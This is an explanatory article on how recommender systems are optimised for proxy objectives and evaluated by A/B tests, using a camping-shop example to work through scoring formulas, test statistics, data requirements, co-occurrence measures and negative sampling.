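# Proxy objectives in recommender systems and the limits of A/B testing

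## How recommender systems are built, scored and tested

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person out of a collection too large for anyone to browse. Shops use recommender systems to suggest products, video and music services use them to suggest what to play next, and news sites use them to suggest articles. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) covers 228 industrial papers from 2020 to 2024 and groups the systems by business goal. Some aim for transactions, such as purchases and bookings, and others for the consumption of content, which operators track through measures such as clicks and viewing time.

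A *recommender policy* is the rule that decides which items to show a user, given what the operator knows about that user. Engineers seldom optimise a policy directly for the result they care about. Instead, they optimise it for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of that result. They then run an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two on a chosen metric.

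Suppose an online shop sells camping equipment. A customer looked at a two-person tent yesterday and has now opened the home page, which has room for ten recommended products.

### From the catalogue to the slate

Those ten products, shown together, are a *slate*. The shop has a few hundred milliseconds to choose them, too little time to run its most accurate model on the whole catalogue, so it narrows the catalogue in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, gives typical numbers of products at each stage for a very large shop. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue of billions, a fast pre-ranking model cuts these to hundreds, and a slower ranking model uses more information about each product and user to put those in order. Many systems add a re-ranking step for aims such as diversity, fairness and monetisation (*E2E-GRec*, 2025).

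Every stage sorts items by a score that someone has to choose. Retrieval often starts from a product the user has just looked at. On the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, the method in *PI2I* (2026) fetches tens of thousands of candidates when a user opens a product page, then narrows them down with a scoring model. ByteDance ran several retrieval channels in parallel, the main one aimed at clicks and orders and others at discovery or advertising. Later stages cannot recover a product that an earlier one has dropped. If the camping shop retrieves only products that resemble the tent, the sleeping bag the customer still needs never reaches the ranking model.

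For the ranking stage, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OneRank*, published the score that the marketplace Shopee uses:

$$\text{score} = w_1\,(q \times r \times v) + w_2\,(q \times e) + w_3\,m$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the user clicks on the product, $r$ is the predicted probability that a click leads to an order, and $v$ is the price. The first term is therefore the expected sales value of showing the product. The second term accounts for advertising revenue, where $e$ is a standard measure of revenue per thousand ad displays. The third accounts for how well the product matches what the user is looking for, as measured by $m$. Engineers tune the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in production.

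The same predictions can give items very different relative scores, depending on the scoring formula. Suppose the camping shop uses only the first term, with $w_1 = 1$. A €200 tent with a 2% chance of a click and a 3% chance of an order after the click scores 0.02 × 0.03 × 200 = 0.12. A €6 gas canister with chances of 10% and 20% scores 0.10 × 0.20 × 6, which is also 0.12. The canister scores five times as high as the tent if the shop ranks by predicted clicks instead, and more than thirty times as high if it ranks by predicted orders.

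Some companies are eliminating the stages. OneRec, which the ByteDance team describes as the main alternative to its own design, replaces them with one generative model. But a ranking model supplies the reward when OneRec is trained, so someone still has to choose a score.

### Four quantities that can come apart

| Quantity | Meaning | In the camping shop |
|---|---|---|
| User value | How much the recommendations benefit the user, by the user's own considered judgement | The customer is glad, a year on, to own what she bought |
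| True outcome | The result the operator wants; companies call its chosen measure the *north star metric* | Profit over several years |
| Pseudo-utility function | The proxy, written as a function that the recommender maximises | Predicted click × predicted order × price |
| Test metric | The number the team reads in the A/B test | Sales per user over two weeks |

A recommender's value to its users already differs from its value to its operator before anyone writes a formula. *Recommendations with a Purpose* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2016) gives the example of a shop that uses its recommender to steer people towards high-margin products. Customers who assume the recommendations are the most relevant or most popular choices may keep making poor purchases and end up dissatisfied, which can eventually hurt the shop too. The two interests are therefore not simply opposed, and how far they diverge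 depends a good deal on how patient the operator is.

The pseudo-utility differs from the true outcome because each convenient signal leaves something out. Zou and Sun describe the usual signals for shops. A click shows interest, but the price may still put the buyer off, so teams add the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a purchase. Cheap, appealing products convert well, but if every order is small, gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, suffers. Teams therefore add that too, and then have to weigh several aims against each other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at YouTube write in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that the mapping from the training reward to the north star metrics is "not guaranteed", and that a model can improve on a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied.

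The pseudo-utility also usually differs from the test metric. ByteDance trains its ranking stages mainly to predict clicks and conversions, but the headline result of its A/B test was a 9.74% rise in gross merchandise value per user. Tang and colleagues trained on clicks, additions to the basket and orders. They reported that in a seven-day test, gross merchandise value per user rose 1.01%, advertising revenue per user rose 0.81%, and the "Bad Query Rate", the share of queries judged irrelevant, fell 2.29%. Only the last of the three concerns the user, and they describe it as a proxy for user satisfaction.

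The test metric is also only a proxy for the true outcome. A test may measure a week or two of sales when the company cares about profit over several years, and gross sales include goods that customers later return. The 2014 blog post *Optimizing things* describes a chain in which the model's error on past ratings is a proxy for a test metric such as daily active users, which is a proxy for the value of the company. According to the post, a good metric correlates with the final goal, allows separate measurements in an experiment, gives results quickly, and has little noise. A model's training objective does extremely well on the last three criteria and badly on the first, which largely explains why engineers work with it every day and consult the north star metric much less often.

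### The ideal problem and the usual substitute

Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, wrote down what a shop would do if nothing stood in its way. Let $s_0$ be everything the shop knows about a customer when she arrives. The shop shows a slate $a_1$, she responds, and the shop's knowledge of her becomes $s_1$; it shows $a_2$, and so on up to some last step $T$. The policy is the set of rules $f_{1:T}$ that turn each history so far into the next slate, $a_t = f_t(s_{0:t-1})$. A utility function $U(s_{0:T})$ assigns a value to a whole history, for instance the profit from that customer over a year. The ideal policy is the one with the highest expected utility, given the data $\mathcal{D}$ collected so far:

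$$f^*_{1:T} = \arg\max_{f_{1:T}} \int U(s_{0:T})\, P(s_{0:T} \mid f_{1:T}, \mathcal{D})\, ds_{0:T}$$

The integral averages over all the histories that could unfold if the shop adopted the policy. Computing it requires a model of how customers respond to slates, including slates the shop has never shown them. The shop also has to plan ahead to maximise it, because today's slate changes what the shop will know tomorrow. If customers compete for something scarce, such as the last ten tents in stock, the utility has to cover many customers at once, which makes the problem larger still. $U$ could be the shop's profit or the customer's own benefit. Rohde knew of no serious attempt to solve the problem in this form, chiefly because the data are nowhere near sufficient.

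What teams solve instead looks similar on paper:

$$\tilde f_{1:T} = \arg\max_{f_{1:T}} \tilde U(f_{1:T})$$

The function $\tilde U$ is the pseudo-utility. It omits the average over customer histories and often has no connection to the records of what the shop showed and what happened next. Rohde points out that a team may define $\tilde U$ on different data. The camping shop could score a product by how often people buy it together with the tent, using baskets from years when the site had no recommendations. Or it could use a language model to rate how closely the product description matches the customer's recent searches. Either score may work well, but neither uses any measurement of what customers do when the shop shows them that product.

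Ranking models trained on clicks are a closer substitute, because they learn from users' responses to past slates. Rohde grants that this resembles optimising the real objective in some ways. But these models make many simplifications, and they optimise a click or an order at one moment rather than the value of a whole history.

### How an A/B test works

The camping shop has trained a new ranking model and wants to know whether to switch. It first randomly assigns some users to the current system (the control group, $C$) and others to the new one (the treatment group, $T$). Group sizes vary between trials. ByteDance split its traffic in half, Shopee gave each group 10%, and Taobao ran its PI2I trial on 5% of traffic for 15 days. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the system they see.

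The shop then records an outcome $Y$ for each user, here spending over two weeks, and compares the averages. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, sets out the standard formulas. With $n_C$ and $n_T$ users in the groups, mean outcomes $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$, and variances $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$, the estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \mu_T - \mu_C, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T}}$$

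and the 95% confidence interval is $\hat\Delta \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. If the shop repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, analysts call the result statistically significant at the 5% level. Equivalently, the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were really equal, is below 0.05.

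Suppose average spending is €10.00 in the control group and €10.20 in the treatment group, with a standard deviation of €40 in both because most visitors buy nothing and a few buy expensive items such as tents. With 100,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about €0.18 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −€0.15 to €0.55, so the shop cannot rule out that the new model has no effect on spending. With a million users in each group, the interval narrows to between €0.09 and €0.31.

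That was a 2% improvement, and tests of mature systems often have to detect much smaller ones. YouTube's switch to a different training algorithm raised one site-wide metric by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. If the camping shop were testing for a 0.2% rise in spending, with the same spread between customers, it would need about 31 million users per group just for the interval around an estimate of that size to exclude zero.

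The interval formula assumes that the averages roughly follow a normal distribution. They do when samples are large enough, but no fixed size is enough in every case. Jeunen tested this assumption on records of about two million users of a consumer app by repeatedly splitting them into two groups that had received the same treatment. The formula worked for most of the 50 types of event he examined but failed for several, and neither how rare an event was nor how skewed its distribution was fully predicted which ones.

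Using the result to predict what will happen after launch requires two further assumptions. The first is that the kinds of users who arrive and the way they respond do not change after the test. The second is that there is no interference, meaning that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users receive. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most online comparisons of machine learning models violate this second assumption.

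People then decide whether to launch the new model, and they rarely look at one number alone. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that a new model for ranking search suggestions at Meta raised search volume by 0.23% (± 0.15) but also slowed the page down. Meta accepted the delay because of the gain. The video-game company NetEase holds a formal "Launch Review" for its gaming-community app, where a candidate with a good main score can still fail because it harms a protected metric.

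### Propose, train, test, keep the winner

Put together, these steps make a cycle. Someone at the camping shop proposes a change to the pseudo-utility, perhaps more weight on orders and less on clicks. The team trains a ranking model on it and checks an *offline metric*, a score computed on stored data without showing anything to live users. If the score looks good, the team runs an A/B test, and if the test goes well, the new model replaces the old one and becomes the control in the next test. Wang and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

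$$\theta^*(k) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,k), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(k))$$

The configuration $k$ covers the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the definition of its reward. For a given $k$, a computer finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise the proxy loss. This takes hours at YouTube. Choosing $k$ is the hard part, because each measurement of the north star metrics $\mathcal{M}$ requires live users and takes days or weeks.

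Until recently, engineers chose among candidate changes by hand. In 2026 several companies reported handing much of this work to agents built on language models. Meta's agents completed 1,097 candidate changes in 31 days and kept 325 of them based on offline scores. The combined model then went into the A/B test that produced the 0.23% result. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations at NetEase and nine launch reviews with positive results from live tests. Engineers there still choose which candidates go to a live test. Nearly all of the selection is therefore based on the proxy, and only candidates that score well on it reach a live test.

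The live test is also a poor guide to what to try next. As Rohde explains, it compares two finished policies by reducing each customer's history to one number and averaging the numbers, which discards details that would help to evaluate a third policy. The camping shop learns that the new model brought in €0.20 more per customer, but not whether doubling the weight on orders would bring in more still, or whether it should replace clicks with returns. *Optimizing things* estimated that a two-week test yields roughly one bit of information, namely which group won. That estimate is slightly low, since the interval also gives the size of the effect, and the shop can look for types of customer who do better with the old model and keep it for them, though this only mixes the two policies it already has.

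New proxies therefore come mostly from judgement informed by past tests. The first version of Meta's agents optimised a measure of click prediction, and its offline gains did not reliably carry over to live users. Li and colleagues traced the fault to search results that were trivially easy to predict. They replaced the measure with a blend of 30% click prediction and 70% prediction of what users do after the click, because post-click prediction had tracked live results more closely in earlier experiments. YouTube's agents keep a journal of past offline and live results to guide their choice of proxies. They cannot make that choice by comparing training losses offline, because clicks are easier to predict than satisfaction. A model trained to predict clicks alone will therefore show a lower loss than one trained to predict both.

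## Why teams optimise a substitute for the outcome

A/B tests do not determine which recommender to build next. Rohde calls the usual practice of optimising a proxy and then A/B testing the result "shooting in the dark", because a test succeeds only if the new proxy happens to track performance better than the old one. He still considers the method "deserving of respect", because optimising the outcome directly is so hard.

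Benhalloum, Genthial and colleagues had already asked why large production systems ignore the theory of reward optimisation and optimise proxies, in *Recommendation Using Reward Modelling and Sophisticated Practical Compromises* (2021). All four, including Rohde, worked at Criteo, an advertising company whose recommender has the unusually clear goal of raising the client's sales or profit. Vague goals therefore cannot fully explain why teams use proxies. The engineers gave two other reasons. It is extremely difficult to predict how users will respond to recommendations unlike those the old system made, and even a team that trusted its predictions would struggle to train a fast recommender to maximise the predicted reward.

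### A thousand interests and a thousand items

Rohde illustrates the shortage of data with a problem much easier than the real one. Each visitor has one of 1,000 known interests, and the system shows her one of 1,000 items. For each interest, one item has a click rate of 0.9% and the other 999 have a rate of 0.1%. The system has to learn which item has the higher rate for each interest.

He asks for enough data to bring the standard error of the difference between the good item and any other down to 0.1 percentage points. If the system shows each item $n$ times to people with a given interest, then

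$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{0.009 \times 0.991 + 0.001 \times 0.999}{n} \approx \frac{0.00992}{n}$$

and a standard error of 0.001 requires about 9,900 showings. There are a million pairs of interest and item, so a system that picked items uniformly at random would need about 10 billion records.

No business would show only random items, because they would get a click 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a perfect recommender. If the system instead shows its current favourite 99% of the time and a random item the other 1%, random showings accumulate a hundred times more slowly, and the number of records needed rises to about a trillion. If the favourite is already the best item, there is little left to learn, and about 100 billion records would be enough because the favourite's click rate is no longer in doubt.

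The figures printed in Rohde's paper are different and inconsistent. He gives 100,000 observations for each of 100,000 pairs, which makes 10 billion records, but he prints a total of 100 million, rising to 10 billion with 1% exploration. Correcting the totals makes them a hundred times larger, so his conclusion that even a toy problem requires absurdly large datasets still holds.

His precision target is stricter than it needs to be, though. The gap between the good item and the rest is 0.8 points, or eight standard errors. Doubling the standard error cuts the data requirement to a quarter:

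| Standard error of the difference | Showings per pair | Records, random logging | Records, 1% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 9,900 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| 0.2 points | 2,500 | 2.5 billion | 250 billion |
| 0.4 points | 620 | 620 million | 62 billion |

The last row is too loose. With 620 showings per pair, the good item would get five or six clicks on average, but about four of the other 999 items would get four or more by luck. The good item would get the most clicks outright for only about six interests in ten. At 0.2 points it would nearly always do so, so 2.5 billion random records is a fairer figure for the toy problem.

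A very large platform could collect 2.5 billion random records. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for the short-video company Kuaishou, whose two main feeds have 400 million daily users. Each user would need to be shown about six random videos. But real catalogues are far larger than 1,000 items. With a million items, the same calculation gives 2.5 trillion random records, or 250 trillion records in total if 1% of them are random.

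*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) considers a company with a million items, 1,000 interests, 1% exploration and a billion records. For each interest there are a million records, of which 10,000 are exploratory. Roughly 99% of the items never appear, and nearly all the others appear once. If the items that appear once each have a true click rate of 1%, about 100 of them will get a click on that showing. Each of those 100 then has an observed click rate of 100%, which a standard correction for how rarely the old system chose the item turns into an estimate of 10,000%.

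### Slates, untried items and training

The value of one product in a slate may depend on its neighbours. With 1,000 products there are 499,500 possible pairs, so a slate of two needs about 500 times as much data as a single recommendation. The camping shop's slate of ten has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible combinations, even ignoring order. Teams therefore make simplifying assumptions, such as that only one item in the slate has any lasting effect. Aouali and colleagues compare that to giving a patient several drugs and ignoring all but one when measuring the result.

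The toy example also assumes that the *logging policy*, the recommender policy running when the company collected its data, occasionally tries everything. If the camping shop always shows gas canisters to people who have looked at tents, its logs contain nothing about how those people respond to sleeping bags, however long it collects them. An A/B test helps a little because it adds the choices of a second policy. *GPR* (2025), which describes an advertising recommender, reports that logged data "provides limited action coverage", and its developers score untried advertisements in a simulation instead. Kuaishou's engineers could not even recover the probabilities with which their older pipeline had chosen its videos, because the pipeline was too complex.

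Training would still be difficult with more data. A small change in a recommender's weights usually leaves the same items at the top, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust them. Engineers can smooth this out by having the recommender choose items at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the weights. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2025) shows that even then, training can stall for a number of steps proportional to the size of the catalogue. The number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially with the catalogue.

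In experiments on catalogues of up to a million items, policies trained to imitate logged choices, with more weight on the choices that had earned more, made better recommenders than policies trained to maximise an estimate of their reward. Ease of training predicted the quality of the final recommender better than the accuracy of the reward estimate did. A team may therefore do better with a substitute even when it has a sound estimate of the real objective.

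### Crediting a sale to a recommendation

Clicks are easy to link to a recommendation because a click lands on a particular item soon after the shop shows it. Sales, viewing time and return visits are harder to link to a single recommendation. Suppose the camping shop shows a customer a sleeping bag on Monday, which she ignores, and a stove on Wednesday, which she clicks. On Saturday she searches for the sleeping bag by name and buys it. Monday's recommendation may have given her the idea, or she may have meant to buy one all along. A rule that credits the last recommendation she clicked would credit the stove recommendation for the sale.

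Teams divide up the credit anyway because it makes the problem tractable. Rohde sets out two assumptions this requires. The value of a customer's history must be the sum of the values at each step, so one customer clicking twice is worth the same as two customers clicking once each. Her response to each slate must also depend only on that slate and what the shop knew at the start, with no new information about her interests emerging along the way. Under these assumptions, a customer who has seen fifty slates supplies fifty training records instead of one.

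Rohde thinks this is a promising simplification, but he denies that any rule for dividing the credit is correct. To find a correct rule, the shop would have to replay the same customer's history many times with a single recommendation changed, which it cannot do. He is right about individual sales, but the shop could measure an average effect by withholding the sleeping bag from a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' total spending. The difference would estimate the *incremental effect* of showing the sleeping bag, meaning the change in outcome compared with not showing it. The shop would need tens of millions of customers per group, as it does to detect any very small change in spending, and it would learn only the average effect of one product.

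Some teams make long-run outcomes easier to optimise by assuming how recommendations affect them. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) hypothesises that recommendations build lasting satisfaction by starting a listening habit with a particular podcast, album or playlist. The system can then predict how many days out of the next 60 the user will return to each item. A recommendation that broadened someone's taste without starting such a habit would get no credit. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) aims for the user to return within a set period, but replaces that goal with a reward based on what the user is likely to do after opening a recommended item.

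### The advantages and costs of a proxy

A proxy avoids many of these problems. The camping shop may have few records of showing sleeping bags to people who had looked at tents, but thousands of customers will have looked at both unprompted. That gives it plenty of data on *co-occurrence*, how often the same users view, buy or like two items. The shop can also use this data to score pairs it has never shown. Benhalloum and colleagues give the example of a system that has never recommended rice to someone with phones in their history. The reward logs contain nothing about that pair, but few people view both products, so rice gets a low score.

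Training is also fast, because Criteo's heuristic compares sampled examples of good and bad recommendations, and none of its calculations grow with the size of the catalogue. The engineers found that the compromise worked extremely well in practice.

But the team has no principled way to tell from stored data alone which of two proxies is closer to the outcome. The camping shop, for example, has to choose whether to count products bought together or viewed together, and whether to count them over a month or a year. Criteo's engineers had no clear way to decide how to sample their good and bad examples except by running A/B tests. Meta likewise relied on earlier live tests when it switched to a mostly post-click measure. Without such tests, people rely on judgement. According to Aouali and colleagues, many companies have an editorial team review a model's recommendations before the live test,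 and some models go forward because their output looks sensible even though they did not score best on the offline metrics.

A proxy that only ranks items also loses information about how much the ranking matters. There may be only two products worth showing one customer, while another would be equally happy with any of twenty. Criteo's training method penalised a ranking mistake equally in both cases.

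### Sharing information between users and items

Unlike real recommenders, the counting example treats every pair of interest and item as a separate unknown. The camping shop can use responses to one sleeping bag to predict responses to another, and it can pool data from customers who behave alike.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Context-lumpable stochastic bandits* how much pooling can reduce the data needed. Without pooling, the number of records needed to find a nearly optimal policy for $S$ interests and $K$ items grows in proportion to $SK/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in average reward that the operator will tolerate. If the interests fall into $r$ groups with identical responses within each group, the requirement drops to about $r(S+K)/\varepsilon^2$, even if the groups aren't known in advance. With 20 groups in the toy problem, $SK$ is a million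 and $r(S+K)$ is 40,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, pooling would cut the requirement 25-fold, from 2.5 billion random records to about 100 million.

The saving disappears if each of the 1,000 interests has a different best item, because no two interests belong in the same group. A more flexible model, treating each interest as a mixture of $r$ basic types, does not help either. *Low-Rank Bandits via Tight Two-to-Infinity Singular Subspace Recovery* (2024) gives the effective size of that problem as $r(S+K) - r^2$. This is 39,600 for 20 types, but a million for 1,000 types, the same as estimating every pair separately. On that reading, Rohde's example is the worst case for sharing, and real tastes are surely more regular.

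How much a real system gains is less clear. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict users' ratings or other feedback from their histories, using two sets of film ratings, a set of Amazon book reviews and data from Netflix. They compared it with simple averages on two measures of error for each dataset, and the model had the lowest error in only two of the eight comparisons. On the book reviews, its mean squared error was 1.11, against 0.73 for predicting each book's average rating. They attribute this to how little of the catalogue each user has tried. The model was a shallow addition to an existing recommender, so a better one might well beat the averages. But the test covered only items that users had chosen for themselves, and predictions for the rest of the catalogue are probably worse.

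*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026), a thesis that Rohde helped to supervise, gives a more encouraging theoretical result. A model that links items through shared hidden factors can learn a good policy even if the logging policy has not tried every item, and its advantage over models that treat each item separately grew with the size of the catalogue. But it learns faster when the logging policy has often shown the best items, so a shop with poor past recommendations benefits less.

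Outside knowledge could reduce the number of records needed far more than grouping could. If the toy system were given the item that matches each interest, it would only have to check that matched items get more clicks than unmatched ones. At Rohde's original precision, that takes about nine million random records instead of 10 billion. In practice, this knowledge would come from something like co-occurrence or the similarity of product descriptions, so the reward model would still contain the proxy as an assumption. Rohde wants to use proxies this way, as starting assumptions that reward data can override. He claimed that nobody can accurately estimate every pair from "the reward signal alone". Sharing information does not refute that, but it makes direct optimisation look more feasible than the figure of a trillion records suggests.

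### What production systems train on now

Several recent systems learn from users' responses to actual recommendations, which makes them more direct than the practice Rohde criticised. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that composes the whole Netflix home page and learns from what users did with the pages they saw. In an A/B test, the model raised the engagement metric that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24%, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent years.

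The training reward is still a proxy. A separate system converts plays, thumbs-up and abandoned titles into numbers, and engineers tune that system through A/B tests. The reward for a page is the sum of the rewards for its titles. The version that Netflix tested live learned a value for each title and row, which is easier than working out how each one contributed to the page as a whole. Netflix had not yet launched a version trained on whole pages. *GenRec* (2026) describes another Netflix ranker, which is trained with more weight on examples that score highly on separate reward models. The team chose this method for its simplicity, stability and cost.

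Kuaishou's engineers based their reward on playing time, which they call "the densest feedback signal" and which correlates closely with time spent in the app and seven-day retention. They also tried a reward model that combined several aims, and needed a live test to find out which was better. Compared with the previous system, the combined reward raised comments in the main app by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%. The playing-time reward raised comments by only 0.9% but time in the app by 0.30%, making it slightly better on the metric Kuaishou treats as most important.

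## Scores from co-occurrence and similarity

The simplest co-occurrence score for a pair of products is the number of customers who bought both. The camping shop calculates this score for each pair and recommends the products with the highest scores.

Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 customers, and 10,000 of them bought a particular two-person tent. The shop can show those tent buyers one more product and is choosing among three. Gas canisters have 200,000 buyers, of whom 3,000 also bought the tent. A groundsheet cut to fit the tent has 500 buyers, of whom 200 bought the tent. A waterproof dry bag, which the shop lists under boating, has 10,000 buyers, of whom 10 bought the tent.

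The raw count puts the gas canister first, but a product that a fifth of all customers own will share buyers with almost anything. Shops therefore usually divide the count by some measure of how popular the two products are. If $n_i$ customers bought product $i$, $n_{ij}$ bought both $i$ and $j$, and the shop has $N$ customers in all, two common versions are

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{n_i\, n_j}$$

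Cosine treats each product as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per customer, and measures the angle between two lists. It equals 1 if exactly the same people bought both products and 0 if nobody bought both. Lift compares the number of shared buyers with the number expected if the two purchases were unrelated. By chance, 2,000 tent buyers would have bought gas canisters, so the actual 3,000 gives a lift of 1.5. Only five tent buyers would have bought the groundsheet by chance, so the actual 200 gives a lift of 40.

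| | Gas canister | Groundsheet | Dry bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers shared with the tent | 3,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Cosine | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| Lift | 1.5 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Tent buyers who buy it if the shop does not show it | 30% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Tent buyers who buy it if the shop shows it | 31% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Incremental effect | 1 point | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

The canister ranks first by raw counts, and the groundsheet ranks first by both cosine and lift. But showing the dry bag to all 10,000 tent buyers would bring 390 extra sales, compared with 100 for the canister and 50 for the groundsheet. Dividing by popularity made the choice worse here, though it would have helped with other numbers.

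The purchase rates without a recommendation are the shared counts divided by 10,000, so co-occurrence cannot measure the effect of showing a product. Training on responses to recommendations is not enough either. Even a model that perfectly predicted purchases after a recommendation would choose the canister, whose 31% purchase rate comes mostly from people who would have bought it anyway.

Real formulas often combine several counts. *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (Kumar and Hosanagar, 2018) describes a US fashion retailer that scored pairs of products on the previous 30 days of browsing and buying. The weights were 70 for sessions in which a shopper viewed both products, 20 for sessions in which she viewed one and bought the other, 5 for people who bought both, and 5 for sessions in which a shopper abandoned one and bought the other. These were the software's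 default weights for recommending substitutes. Retailers that want to recommend complements usually put more weight on purchases.

### Learning vectors from sampled pairs

Counts are unreliable for products with few shared buyers, so many systems learn a list of numbers, or vector, for each user and each item. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, describe the standard version, called matrix factorisation. If user $u$ has vector $w_u$ and item $i$ has vector $h_i$, the score is their inner product:

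$$s_{ui} = w_u \cdot h_i = \sum_f w_{uf}\, h_{if}$$

Training might produce a dimension with high values for people who camp in winter and for the products they buy. Two customers with no purchases in common can end up with similar vectors if other people tend to buy the first customer's products along with the second's.

Larger systems often use a *two-tower model*, in which one neural network turns a user's history into a vector and another turns an item into a vector. The score is still the inner product of the two vectors. The shop can compute the item vectors in advance and use an approximate search to find the highest scores without checking every product.

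Learning these vectors takes examples of bad recommendations as well as good ones, and purchase records contain only good ones. A customer who has not bought a sleeping bag may not want one, or she may buy one next week. If the shop labelled every missing purchase as a zero, a flexible enough model would learn to give a zero to everything the shop could recommend. Rendle and colleagues instead assume that a user prefers items she has chosen to items she has not, and train on pairs. For a chosen item $i$ (the "positive") and another item $j$ (the "negative"), the loss is

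$$\ell = -\log \sigma(s_{ui} - s_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is 0.13 when the positive item scores two points higher than the negative item, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the positive item scores two points lower. The training algorithm repeatedly draws a user and a pair of items and adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the loss. Criteo's recommender used the same kind of loss.

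Engineers have to decide how to draw the positives and negatives, and that decision determines which items the finished model ranks highest. Let $p(i \mid u)$ be the probability of drawing item $i$ as a positive for users like $u$, and $q(i)$ the probability of drawing it as a negative. Training pushes $i$ above $j$ with frequency $p(i \mid u)\,q(j)$ and $j$ above $i$ with frequency $p(j \mid u)\,q(i)$. The average loss is lowest when the two pushes balance, which happens when

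$$s_{ui} - s_{uj} = \log\frac{p(i \mid u)}{q(i)} - \log\frac{p(j \mid u)}{q(j)}$$

A model flexible enough to reach this point ranks items by $p(i \mid u)/q(i)$.

The camping shop can draw its positives from the other purchases of people who bought the tent. If it draws negatives uniformly from the catalogue, the model ranks products by raw count and puts the gas canister first. If it draws them in proportion to sales, the model ranks by lift and puts the groundsheet first. Drawing them in proportion to the square root of sales gives the cosine ranking. More generally, the shop could draw negatives in proportion to any power of sales. The groundsheet overtakes the canister at a power of about 0.45, and no power puts the dry bag first.

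The sampling rule is therefore the pseudo-utility function. The shop can keep the same records, network and loss, and still get a different recommender by changing how it draws negatives. The choice of positives has just as much influence. (The result is slightly different in the original method, which never draws a user's own past choices as negatives.)

In *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, Cheng (2026) derives a similar result for models trained to pick the chosen item out of the whole catalogue. Apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, the best possible score is the logarithm of lift plus the logarithm of the item's popularity. For the canister this is log 1.5 + log 0.2 = log 0.3, where 0.3 is the share of tent buyers who own one. Such a model therefore ranks items in the same order as raw counts.

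Comparing each positive with the whole catalogue takes too long when there are millions of items, so many companies use the positives of other users in the same training batch as negatives. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues explain in *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) that popular items then appear often as negatives, and training pushes their scores down too far. The usual remedy is to subtract the logarithm of an item's sampling probability from its score during training, as Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou have all done.

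For the tent, this correction would move the model from the groundsheet back to the canister. That makes sense if the aim is to predict the next purchase, but a shop that wants extra sales has no general reason to prefer either version. Khrylchenko and colleagues work at Yandex, where a music service's production model combines 8,192 uniformly drawn negatives with 8,192 from the batch. They also found a small error in the standard correction, which treats the positive as if it were also drawn at random. Fixing the error improved results on public and company data.

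Some negatives are items the user would have liked. Nearly every time the training algorithm draws the dry bag for a tent buyer, it draws it as a negative, so the model learns that tent buyers do not want dry bags. *Correct and Weight* (2026) proposes treating the items drawn for user $u$ as a mixture of positives and true negatives, $p_u = \tau_u^+ p_u^+ + \tau_u^- p_u^-$, and solving for the true negatives:

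$$p_u^-(i) = \frac{p_u(i) - \tau_u^+\, p_u^+(i)}{\tau_u^-}$$

This reduces the weight on negatives that resemble the user's known positives. But the estimate of $p_u^+$ comes from items that users have already chosen, so the reweighting would do little for the dry bag.

### Why a ranking loss ignores the cost of a mistake

Benhalloum and colleagues use a toy catalogue of five phones, five books and a beer to show what a ranking leaves out. For a customer interested in telephony, ranking by co-occurrence puts phones 1 to 5 first, then the books, then the beer. The system shows two items at a time, and a separate reward model gives the probability of a click on each pair.

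| Items shown to the telephony customer | Pairs of items out of order | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Phones 1 and 2 | 0 | 20% |
| Phones 4 and 5 | 6 | 18% |
| Book 1 and phone 2 | 6 | 6% |

The middle column shows the number of pairs in the full list that are in the wrong order, assuming the remaining items keep their places. Showing phones 4 and 5 puts each ahead of three better phones. Showing book 1 and phone 2 puts the book ahead of all five phones, and phone 2 ahead of phone 1. Both lists contain six errors, but the first reduces clicks by two percentage points and the second by 14.

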